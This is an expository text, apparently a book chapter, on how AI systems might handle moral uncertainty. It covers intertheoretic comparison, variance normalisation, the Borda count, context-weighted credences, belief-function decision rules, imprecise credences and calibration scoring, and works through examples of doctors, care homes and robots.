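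Even closely related theories can lack a common scale. Utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off. Both agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but this agreement isn't enough to match their scales. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a version of prioritarianism that takes the square root of each person's years of life. If a drug gives nine more years to a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 - √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, it is still 9 for the utilitarian but only about 0.54 for the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

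Their own answer is that a strict honesty theory and a mild one are different theories, even if they rank every option identically. The doctor should divide the credence of 0.3 between them, relying on intuitions about cases and on general arguments, as in the rest of ethics. If the strict version has the original scores and the mild one has a tenth of them, the doctor should be honest if the strict version gets more than about 0.09 of the total credence. The method can then handle the problem, but the doctor may have no better idea how to divide the 0.3 than how to compare the scales.

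### Methods that need no common scale

If two theories can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend *variance normalisation*. For each theory, the program subtracts the average score from every option's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then takes the weighted average as before. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change the result, because the division cancels it.

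Some moral theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's may be one of them, because it ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help, but it seems to make no sense to ask how much worse. For such theories they use the Borda count, a voting rule that ordinary reward models also follow. An option's score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The program then weights these scores by its credence in each theory.

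We can see how the methods differ if the doctor has a third option, Z, which is to describe the treatment truthfully but as encouragingly as possible.

| Option | Wellbeing theory (0.7) | Honesty theory (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness | After variance normalisation | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: deceive | 10 | -20 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Y: explain | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | -0.74 | -0.8 |
| Z: encourage | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.47 | 0 |

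Variance normalisation picks Z, which is nearly the best option on both theories. The Borda count picks X because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

The argument for normalising the variance is that it makes each theory's influence depend only on its credence. An earlier proposal by Ted Lockhart treated every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. This gives too much influence to theories that sort all actions into "permitted" and "forbidden". Suppose someone could save their family by lying to a murderer at the door. They are 99 percent sure of a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1 percent sure that lying is absolutely forbidden. If we apply Lockhart's rule to all possible actions, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as that agony is on the utilitarian one, so the rule implies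 that they should not lie.

Variance normalisation can also give odd results. If Y becomes unavailable, the doctor should switch from Z to X, even though the doctor would not have chosen Y anyway. With only two options, any two theories that disagree each give their preferred option a score of 1 and the other -1, so the method follows the more likely theory however much is at stake. It would have recommended deception in the original choice between X and Y. Normalising over all conceivable options instead of the available ones would avoid the first problem, but nobody could do that calculation. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to use the available options, though they say they are not confident about this.

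The Borda count does better when one option is a good compromise. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a judge who is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot after an acquittal. The judge can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

The most likely theory, with a credence of 0.35, ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal last. A second theory, with a credence of 0.34, ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last. A third, with a credence of 0.31, ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last. Following the most likely theory would convict an innocent person. A retrial has the highest credence-weighted Borda score, at 0.68, followed by acquittal at -0.08 and conviction at -0.60.

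The Borda count's recommendation also depends on how we divide up the options. In one of the book's examples, a bystander can divert a runaway train by flicking a switch, and the Borda count recommends doing so. But if the switch can move left or right and we list these as two options, the Borda count recommends doing nothing. We can fix this by giving each option a size and dividing that size when we split the option, but somebody has to choose the sizes.

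The *moral parliament*, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 based on work with Toby Ord, replaces the formula with an imagined negotiation. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Under plain majority rule, the doctor's 70 wellbeing delegates would always defeat the 30 honesty delegates. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. Without a deal, they would then expect a 0.7 chance of X and a 0.3 chance of Y, which is worth 8.8 on the wellbeing theory and -12.5 on the honesty theory. Z is worth 9 and 4, so both groups gain by agreeing on it, without having to compare the two scales. However, the outcome can depend on the rules of bargaining, such as who makes the first offer, and the moral theories don't determine those rules.

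### Extreme theories and repeated ones

If the theories' scales can be compared, a theory with large enough numbers can dominate the average even when the credence in it is very low. Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which deceiving a patient scores -10,000. That theory alone lowers X's average by 10 points, more than the 7 points that the wellbeing theory adds.

MacAskill and colleagues consider the extreme case of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism but gives 1 percent credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One percent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so if Doug maximizes expected moral value, he must let the ten people die. But he should presumably also give some credence to a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. Then both options score minus infinity, and the method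 can't recommend either.

Doug can't avoid the problem by giving such theories a credence of 0, because no later argument could then raise that credence, just as no evidence could raise the probability of a disease that Pathfinder had ruled out. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating absolutist theories as only ranking the options, and using the Borda count for them. Their main reply is that the problem isn't special to ethics, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same problem in ordinary decision theory. That is true, but a machine's designer still has to solve both problems.

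A minority theory can also be decisive even when no infinite values are involved, and sometimes it should be. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. MacAskill and colleagues put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. By their rough estimate, someone with a credence of at least 0.1 in Singer's conclusion ought to give the money, while someone whose credence is below 0.01 may keep it.

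The number of theories on the list can matter too. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to utilitarianism and 0.4 to a rival, and follows whichever theory they find most likely. If they then learn that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and give each 0.3, they must now follow the rival, although nothing relevant to the decision has changed. Defenders of this rule have replied that two versions count as one theory only if they never disagree in any situation the person will face. But then a person with a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism would have to follow utilitarianism, even when all 98 versions conflict with it.

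Expected choiceworthiness avoids this as long as the versions split the original credence. It goes wrong if a programmer gives every theory on the list an equal credence. With one wellbeing theory and one honesty theory, each gets 0.5, but if the programmer has read about three kinds of honesty theory, they get a total of 0.75. This repeats the Chernobyl mistake by counting three versions of one idea as three independent reports.

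### Moral uncertainty in machines

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that because moral philosophers disagree, designers should build machines that are uncertain about morality, and he described a computational framework based on expected choiceworthiness. In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, on simple simulated versions of the trolley problem. Each moral theory supplied its own rewards, and the researchers had to trade these off without a common scale. In one method the theories influenced decisions through votes that carried a penalty, and another used variance normalisation. Uncertainty helped curb the extreme behaviour that a single theory could produce.

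Someone has to supply the credences in these systems. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, take them from the share of people who support each theory, as measured by surveys about simplified dilemmas. If 60 percent of people favour utilitarianism, a credence of 0.6 measures its popularity, which may be the right basis for a public robot but is not the probability that utilitarianism is true.

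Szabo and Modgil argue that a robot should adjust such credences to its circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. One room holds scarce insulin that might save many diabetics, and another holds an unconscious patient. The robot can save either the insulin or the patient, but not both. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but relies on a forecast that the blockade will continue, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to make that forecast well. A rule such as "save people in immediate danger" doesn't require a forecast.

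They give each theory's assessment of each action a reliability number between 0 and 1. The robot multiplies the theory's credence by that number, then rescales the results so that the credences for each action add to 1. Suppose utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and has a reliability of 0.1 for the left room, while a rule-based theory starts with 0.4 and has a reliability of 1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to credences of 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the rule-based theory. For the right room, where both assessments are reliable, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

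### How a unanimous verdict gets overturned

Because the credences now differ from one action to another, the robot can reject an option that scores highest under every theory. Szabo and Modgil show this with two theories that both score the left room higher. Act utilitarianism scores each action by its consequences, giving the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism applies rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. It gives the left room 4 by calculation and the right room 3 by a rule about saving lives.

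With fixed credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the left room scores 2.2 and the other scores 1.2. If the robot's calculations are poor for both rooms, every assessment except the one based on the rule has a reliability of 0.1.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: credence × reliability | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: credence × reliability | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
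| Credences after rescaling | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 | 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories favour going left. This happens because most of the weight for the left room falls on the theory with low numbers, while nearly all the weight for the right room falls on the theory with high ones. The result violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires the overall ranking to put one option above another whenever every theory does.

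Szabo and Modgil prove that the principle fails for a wide class of methods. Their proof needs one theory to score the worse option higher than another theory scores the better one, as in this example, where the scores are 3 and 1. If context can change the credences freely, we can put nearly all the weight on the first theory when scoring the worse option, and nearly all of it on the second when scoring the better option.

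Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had a lower admission rate than men overall, but a higher rate in four of the six largest departments. Their overall rate was lower mainly because they tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a fault, and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

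There are reasons to doubt this. Men and women at Berkeley really did apply to different departments, but the robot creates the difference in weights itself. The reversal also depends on where each theory's scale starts, and in many moral theories that zero point has no meaning. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, they become 1 and 0. This would not change the choice if the credences were fixed, since both options lose the same amount, but with the adjusted credences the left room now wins by 1 to 0.

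A slow computer is a reason to distrust the forecast about the blockade, not evidence against utilitarianism, so the robot could apply its doubt to the forecast instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that it thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the blockade will end soon. If it does, the insulin is worth nothing and saving the patient scores 1 on act utilitarianism. The expected scores for left and right become 0.3 and 0.7 on act utilitarianism, and 1.2 and 3 on two-level utilitarianism. The robot still goes right, but right now scores higher on both theories. Using one number for belief in a theory and trust in a calculation repeats what MYCIN's developers did when they let a certainty factor stand for both the strength of the evidence and their trust in the rule.

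Szabo and Modgil are still right that a number from a survey can mislead in a real fire. A fixed credence in a theory's advice resembles an expert-system rule that lacks modularity, like William Clancey's rule about clouds and rain, which needed a different strength in summer. But correcting the numbers by multiplication can bring back another old problem, double counting. Szabo and Modgil list limited computing power and uncertainty about consequences as separate features of a situation, though they note that the two are closely related. If a designer enters 0.1 for each, utilitarianism's credence for the left room falls from 0.13 to about 0.015, even if both numbers describe the same bad forecast. Their alternative rule, which takes the lowest of the numbers, avoids double counting but would also ignore a second problem that was separate from the first. They don't claim that agents ought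 to use either rule.

### Where the analogy with diagnosis breaks down

Pathfinder's expert could estimate how often a feature appears in Hodgkin's disease because he had seen many patients whose diagnosis was later settled. The evidence for moral theories consists largely of intuitions, such as the feeling that it is wrong to push a man in front of a train to save five others. To update on this feeling, we need to know how likely people would be to have it if utilitarianism were true and if it were false.

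People disagree on these numbers. Someone who thinks such feelings come entirely from evolution and upbringing would consider them equally likely whether utilitarianism is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism stays at 0.5. Someone who thinks careful reflection tends to track moral truth might consider the feeling four times as likely if utilitarianism is false, and would drop to 0.2. We have no file of solved moral cases that could show which of them is right. MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave open what credences people should have, arguing only that people should be less sure of their moral views than they usually are, because ethics is difficult and thoughtful people disagree.

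It can make sense to assign a credence to a moral theory even though a true one would presumably be true in every possible world. The thousandth digit of π is also fixed in every possible world, but someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7. The example doesn't show how to choose a credence for a moral theory, because it relies on there being ten possible digits that we have no reason to treat differently, and on a calculation that can settle the bet.

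Researchers who train language models on moral questions face the same lack of answers. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) have a model choose from 37 moral and psychological "grounds" before it reasons about a dilemma. One group of grounds covers moral uncertainty, but the model doesn't assign credences to theories. To get training data with correct answers, they describe a character with stated priorities and ask what that character would find acceptable. This method raised the models' scores on their main test by an average of 3.71 points out of 100. It teaches a model to apply a given set of values, but doesn't settle how much confidence those values deserve.

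Moral theories also overlap in a way that the diseases on Pathfinder's list did not. One doctor who says "70 percent wellbeing, 30 percent honesty" may be unsure which of two theories is true, while another may be certain that both things matter and that wellbeing matters more. With suitable scales, both doctors would make the same choices from the table above, but they differ in what they should do before choosing. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she came to believe about chimpanzees after long reflection. The unsure doctor has a reason to buy such a letter, but the doctor who is certain of the mixture doesn't. A program that stores only 0.7 and 0.3 lacks the information needed to determine whether further thought would be worthwhile.

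Finally, the true theory may not be on the list. A program for moral decisions can reserve a credence of 0.2 for "some other theory", much as a diagnostic program can allow for an unlisted disease. But it then needs that theory's score for each option, and nobody knows those scores. If the programmer gives every option the same score under "some other theory", the program chooses as it would if its list were complete.

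## Ignorance, disagreement and unsettled values

Suppose a care home asks an AI system whether the home may put location tags on residents with dementia who can no longer consent. The system replies that there is a 50 percent chance this is permissible. That number could fit at least four different situations.

| What lies behind the 50 percent | In the care home | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
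| No evidence | The tags are new, and the system has found no arguments about them | Almost any good argument |
| Balanced evidence | Safety and dignity provide strong reasons on opposite sides | An argument strong enough to outweigh one side |
| Disagreement | Half the families are sure that tags are fine, and half are sure that they are wrong | Families changing their minds |
| Unformed values | A daughter deciding for her mother can't rank safety against freedom | Experience, such as a week's trial |

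Having little evidence doesn't in itself justify a probability of 50 percent. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, points out that we know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet 50 percent is clearly about right. The symmetry between odd and even suggests that number. But if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, no such symmetry suggests how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. "Permissible" and "wrong" are more like the contents of the bag, so having two options doesn't justify giving each a probability of one half.

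The daughter's difficulty is different again, because she may already know everything relevant about the tags. A utility can be imprecise because a person lacks experience, and Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection can't make up for that lack.

### Splitting the uncommitted belief

Dempster-Shafer theory can separate the first two situations because it records how much belief the evidence leaves uncommitted. If the evidence supports "permissible" to degree 0.3 and "wrong" to degree 0.2, and leaves 0.5 uncommitted, then "permissible" has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.8.

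Philippe Smets, who kept conflict visible in his version of the theory, proposed splitting the uncommitted part evenly when someone has to act. This gives "permissible" a probability of 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A system with a 0.55 to 0.45 split and nothing uncommitted would produce the same number. Smets wanted a probability at this stage because people whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be led into a series of bets that is sure to lose.

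An even split depends on how we list the possibilities. If we divide "permissible" into "permissible without reservation" and "permissible but regrettable", the two together receive two-thirds of the uncommitted part, and the probability of "permissible" rises to 0.63. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) shows how this can affect a choice between investments. An investor who averages the payoffs over three economic scenarios picks one stock, but picks another after dividing the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars. Smets's answer was to settle the list before betting, but it isn't always clear which list to choose.

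People also don't seem to treat unknown chances as an even split. In some informal experiments, an urn held one red ball, and the others were an unknown mixture of five other colours. People won $100 if they guessed the colour of a ball drawn at random. With seven balls, an even split gives each of the other colours 1.2 balls on average, so it favours betting on one of them. But everyone chose red when there were seven balls or fewer, and several people preferred another colour only when there were eight or more.

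### Rules for choosing

Strat (1990) observes in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that when there isn't enough information, no theory can recommend an action without further assumptions. The main decision rules differ in what they assume about the uncommitted belief. Suppose, using invented figures, that tagging is worth 10 if permissible and -10 if wrong, and that leaving residents untagged is worth 0.

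| Rule | Value of tagging | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: count the uncommitted part as "wrong" | 0.3 × 10 - 0.7 × 10 = -4 | Don't tag |
| Optimistic: count it as "permissible" | 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 10 = 6 | Tag |
| Even split | 0.55 × 10 - 0.45 × 10 = 1 | Tag |
| Hurwicz: mix the pessimistic and optimistic values, with weight α on the pessimistic one | 6 - 10α | Tag if α is below 0.6 |
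| Compare both ends of the range | -4 to 6 | No ranking |

If the division were firmly 0.55 to 0.45, tagging would be the best choice under every rule, with a value of 1. The rules differ only because of the uncommitted half, which the single number 0.55 does not show.

Strat interprets α as the person's probability that the missing information will turn out badly. This makes sense when the system lacks a fact, such as what a resident said about tags before becoming ill, but less sense for the daughter, because no missing fact will settle how she ranks safety and freedom.

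Another rule minimises regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available. Under this rule, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. In Denœux's investment example, the rule selects the second of four stocks, but it selects the fourth once a fifth is added.

The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray supported a version of the Hurwicz rule in which only the best and worst possible outcomes matter when we are completely ignorant. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, illustrate the argument with two offers. The first pays $0, $1 or $1,000, and the second pays $0, $999 or $1,000. Most people would prefer the second, but someone who knows nothing about which situations lead to which prizes has no reason to prefer either. For example, if the first offer pays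 $0, $1, $1,000 and $1,000 in four possible situations, and the second pays $0, $0, $999 and $1,000 in the same four, the first never pays less than the second. Under other arrangements of the same prizes, the second never pays less than the first.

The argument works for complete ignorance, but we are rarely that ignorant about ethics. A system that used this rule too readily would base its decisions on the most extreme moral views on its list and ignore the moderate ones.

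Denœux and Shenoy's own theory gives each option a range of utilities, and ranks one option above another only if both ends of its range are at least as high. A care home might be able to say only that its α is between 0.2 and 0.4. Tagging is then worth between 2 and 4, so the theory recommends it. If α is between 0.5 and 0.7, tagging is worth between -1 and 1, and the theory doesn't rank it against leaving residents untagged.

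### Scoring goals instead of outcomes

All these rules need a utility for every outcome. In a paper on "constructive decision theory", which he completed in December 1982 but did not publish until 2016, Glenn Shafer questioned whether people have such utilities. As he later summarised it, value usually has limited detail, just as belief does. To say exactly how much a new car is worth to you, you would have to work through an open-ended list of possibilities, such as losing your licence or becoming too ill to drive, and judge how likely each one is and how much it would matter.

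*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986), which grew out of an appendix to the paper, describes an expected-utility calculation as merely an argument by analogy with a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance.

Shafer's alternative starts with goals, which people have to make for themselves. Each option's score is the total weight of the goals it achieves minus the total weight of those it rules out. If the results are uncertain, we take the belief that the option will achieve each goal, subtract the belief that it will rule that goal out, and multiply the difference by the goal's weight. The score is the sum of these products.

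In this invented example, a patient is choosing between a strong treatment and a standard one that is less likely to affect her fertility. Each pair of numbers gives the belief that the treatment achieves the goal and the belief that it rules the goal out.

| Goal | Weight | Strong treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive for five years | 3 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.2 |
| Still be able to have children | 2 | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.1 |
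| Score | | 3 × 0.6 - 2 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9 |

The method ranks the standard treatment first unless she gives survival a weight above about 6.7. She has to choose two goals and decide roughly how they compare, but she doesn't have to put a number on every life she might lead. If the beliefs are ordinary probabilities, the method gives the same ranking as expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the total weight of the goals it meets.

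The final score can again hide ignorance. A goal with strong evidence on both sides, 0.5 for success and 0.5 for failure, adds nothing to the score, and neither does a goal with no evidence. Denœux suggests a stricter comparison that avoids this, in which one option beats another only if it achieves at least as much and rules out no more. Suppose the patient gives survival a weight of 6. The standard treatment then scores slightly higher, 2.8 to 2.6. But the strong treatment achieves more (4.4 against 4.2) and also rules out more (1.8 against 1.4), so neither treatment beats the other under the stricter comparison.

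New information can also make goals incompatible. If a test shows that only the strong treatment can save the patient, she may have to give up one of her goals or revise its weight. Denœux and Shenoy find the theory intriguing but think it needs much more work before people can use it widely. Still, someone whose values are still forming might at least be able to answer the questions involved in applying it.

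### Sets of credences and Elga's two bets

Some philosophers represent unspecific evidence with a set of credences. A system might use every credence from 0.3 to 0.8 that tagging is permissible, and update each with Bayes' theorem. The set has the same bounds as a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.8, but updating can change them differently. If a new argument has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "wrong", the set's range becomes 0.18 to 0.67. Dempster's rule, given the corresponding support of 0.5 for "wrong", produces a range of 0.18 to 0.47.

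The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* points out that the lowest and highest credences in a set don't fully describe it. Two advisers with firm credences of 0.3 and 0.8 have the same limits as one adviser who can't narrow the range from 0.3 to 0.8. A system that stores only the limits can't distinguish disagreement from indecision.

Designers also have to decide which options a set of credences rules out. Suppose the home could tag everyone, which is worth 10 if tagging is permissible and -10 if it is wrong, or ban tags, which is worth -10 if tagging is permissible and 10 if it is wrong. It could also tag residents only at night, which is worth -1 either way. Night tagging is never the best option, because tagging everyone beats it when the credence that tagging is permissible is above 0.45, and a ban beats it when that credence is below 0.55. The rule of E-admissibility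 therefore removes night tagging. The rule of maximality keeps it, because neither alternative beats it at every credence in the set. A pessimist would choose it, since its worst expected value is -1, compared with -4 for tagging everyone and -6 for a ban.

Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences, because no acceptable rule connects such credences to action. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both beforehand:

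- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both would be foolish. Someone with a single credence would never refuse both, because A is favourable below 0.6 and B above 0.4. But with the range, each bet is favourable at some credences and unfavourable at others, so a rule that lets you refuse any such bet lets you refuse both.

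The same pattern can arise with moral claims. Suppose a charity is unsure whether the suffering of fish matters. One project would expand a fishery, doing 10 units of harm if it matters and 15 units of good if it doesn't. Another would close a different fishery, doing 15 units of good if it matters and 10 units of harm if it doesn't. Funding both does 5 units of good either way, but a charity that rejects each project as too uncertain does nothing.

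Elga considers several defenses of imprecise credences. You could bet as if your credence were the middle of the range, 0.45, but then you would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and there would be little reason to reject precise credences. You could narrow the range after each choice, but choosing a raincoat isn't evidence that it will rain. You could plan to accept B if you refuse A. Elga replies that if you care only about money, B offers the same gains and losses whether or not you refused A, so refusing B can't be irrational in one case and not the other.

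Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise credences, accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. Others reply that a cautious person would accept both. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through this reply using the pessimistic rule. If you took A, taking B as well guarantees 5, while refusing it leaves a worst expected value of -5. If you refused A, taking B has a worst expected value of -7.5, so you would refuse it too. Looking ahead, you see that taking A leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so you take A.

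Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, so they can't look ahead as this reply requires. This is less of a problem for a program that stores a fixed range and applies a fixed rule. But the program also needs information that the second bet is coming. Without it, a program using the pessimistic rule rejects both bets and misses the sure gain. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) also offers a rule that handles the two bets, then constructs a harder puzzle for people with imprecise credences.

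Elga's objection to planning seems weaker for a public service than for someone who cares only about money. Families rely on a care home to be consistent, so breaking an earlier plan harms them. A system could also record the options it has turned down and check later choices against that record.

Very wide ranges create a further problem in ethics, because they may leave every option unranked. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Elga's paper of the same title in dismissing an argument that impartial altruism can't justify preferring any action over another. But Elga concludes only that each rational person has precise credences. That conclusion doesn't specify what those credences should be or require two people with the same evidence to agree.

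### Options on a par

More evidence might narrow a range of credences, but some philosophers think options can remain unranked even when we know everything relevant. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

The usual argument relies on a small improvement. Suppose the patient finds neither treatment better than the other. A nurse then tells her that the strong treatment requires one less night in hospital than she thought. If the treatments had been exactly equal, this would make the strong one better. Many people in her position would still find neither better, so it seems the treatments weren't equal to begin with.

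Critics reply that one treatment may be better without the patient knowing it, or that "better" may be too vague to settle the case. Her choices alone can't show who is right. The care home's range of -4 to 6 has the same effect, since raising the value of leaving residents untagged from 0 to 1 still doesn't rank the options. There, the ranking is missing because the home lacks evidence about whether tagging is permissible, which it could look for. If the patient's treatments are on a par, there is no ranking for further research to find.

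Unranked options can also lead to bad sequences of choices. A patient who has the improved strong treatment could switch to the standard one, since neither is better, and then to the strong treatment without the improvement. Each switch seems acceptable, but she ends up with a worse treatment than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, which requires her, or a system acting for her, to remember those earlier options.

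### When the inputs are opposed values

Dempster's rule discards conflicting combinations of evidence and rescales the rest, as in Zadeh's example of two doctors and a brain tumour. This can be reasonable when witnesses report on a single fact. Denœux states that the theory assumes exactly one possibility on the list is true. If a patient has only one disease, two doctors who name different diseases can't both be right, so we can remove that combination.

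Two groups can hold opposed values without either being mistaken. Suppose one group of families gives 0.99 of its support to tagging everyone and 0.01 to locking the doors, while another gives 0.99 to removing all restrictions and 0.01 to locking the doors. Dempster's rule assigns locking the doors a belief of 1, even though both groups gave it almost no support. The rule discards the other 99.99 percent of the combined mass, which represented what the groups actually wanted.

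Rescaling can also turn a modest majority into near certainty. Suppose 60 families support tagging and 40 oppose it, and a program treats each family's opinion as independent support of 0.6 for its side. Each opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, so the 20 extra supporters give odds of 2.5^20, or about 90 million to one, in favor of tagging. Those odds would be right if the families were independent witnesses to a fact and each was that reliable. As a description of what the families want, they omit the opposition of 40 families.

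Bayes' theorem would do the same with these likelihood ratios, so replacing Dempster's rule isn't enough. The mistake is treating preferences as evidence about one hidden answer when the question is what the families want. If each side gives its own position a support of 1, Dempster's rule has nothing left to rescale and returns no result.

Smets's version would keep the conflict as a number. That is safer, but the number doesn't show which families disagree or what they disagree about.

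### Acting without a complete ranking

A system for the care home should therefore record each group's preferences separately, along with the group's size and how strongly its members feel. It should keep the evidence about whether tagging is permissible in a separate record that shows the uncommitted part. It should also be able to record people such as the daughter as "not yet decided" without converting this to 0.5.

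This requires more questions and more storage than a single score, and it often leaves several options open, so somebody has to choose how to decide between them. The home could let families vote, but that would produce a decision, not a probability that tagging is right. It could also use the pessimistic rule, but the result would depend on what counts as the bad outcome, as it does with the cautious reward models.

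Waiting for a better answer is also a choice, and it puts the resident at risk if she may walk out tonight. A tag that staff can remove after a week would limit the harm if tagging turns out to be wrong, and would give her daughter some experience on which to form a view. But many decisions can't be made reversible, such as whether to give a treatment that causes infertility. For those, the home or hospital needs to agree in advance who will decide when the system can't rank the options. The system should record that person's choice without raising its credence that the choice was right.

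## Calibration when the right answer is a moral judgment

If an AI system tells a care home that it is 80 percent sure location tags are permissible, the home needs to know how often the system is right when it is 80 percent sure. We could check a weather forecaster by counting how many of the days with an 80 percent forecast had rain. Statisticians turned this kind of check into exact rules for scoring probabilities, and Dennis Lindley used such rules to argue that expert systems should represent uncertainty only with probability. Developers now train language models with the same rules. But scoring requires a set of correct answers to compare against, and moral questions don't come with one.

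### Grading a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) discusses a case where it rains only 20 percent of the time when a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance. A listener who knows this record can treat the forecaster's 30 percent as 20 percent, so a consistent error does little harm as long as someone keeps the record.

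The Brier score grades forecasts one at a time. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. Suppose a system says 0.8 for every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. Its penalty is 0.04 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. If it had said 0.6, the average would have been 0.24. In general, if a system says q and is right a share p of the time:

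average penalty = p × (1 - p) + (q - p)²

Only the second part depends on the stated number, and it is zero when q equals p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004). Some natural-looking rules are not strictly proper, including the average probability given to the true outcome, which the experiments on imprecise Bayesian networks used.

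A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still tell us very little. If it rains on 60 percent of days, a forecaster who says "60 percent" every morning is calibrated without looking at the sky, and has an average squared error of 0.24. Another forecaster says 90 percent on half the days and 30 percent on the other half, and is right about both groups. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has an average squared error of 0.15 and is much more useful to someone planning a picnic. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call the second forecaster more refined.

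### Lindley's argument

Someone could accept all this and still prefer to state degrees of belief that are not probabilities. In 1982 Lindley tried to show that this preference makes no sense for anyone who expects to be graded. A person may attach any numbers they like to a set of claims, and a grader later penalises each number according to whether the claim was true. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out the four assumptions:

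- The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate claims.
- A reasonable person doesn't state numbers if some other numbers would do at least as well however things turn out, and better in at least one case.
- There is exactly one acceptable number for a claim that is certainly false, and a higher one for a claim that is certainly true.
- The penalty changes smoothly as the stated number changes, with some further technical conditions.

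Lindley proved that the person's numbers must then be probabilities, or must turn into probabilities under a fixed formula. If x is the stated number, and F and T are the slopes of the penalty at x when the claim is false and when it is true:

probability = F / (F - T)

With the Brier score, F is 2x and T is -2(1 - x), so the formula returns x. If a grader uses the fourth power of the gap instead of the square, someone who is 77 percent sure does best by saying 0.6, and someone facing three equally likely diagnoses does best by saying 0.44 for each. Those three numbers add up to 1.33, so they aren't probabilities, but the formula turns each back into one third.

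Belief functions generally fail this test. In Dempster-Shafer theory, total ignorance means a belief of 0 in both a claim and its negation. But 0 is also the value for a claim that is certainly false, so the formula would give both a probability of 0, even though one of them must be true. In *Reply to Shafer*, Lindley (1981) concluded that Shafer's degrees of belief were inadmissible under any scoring rule.

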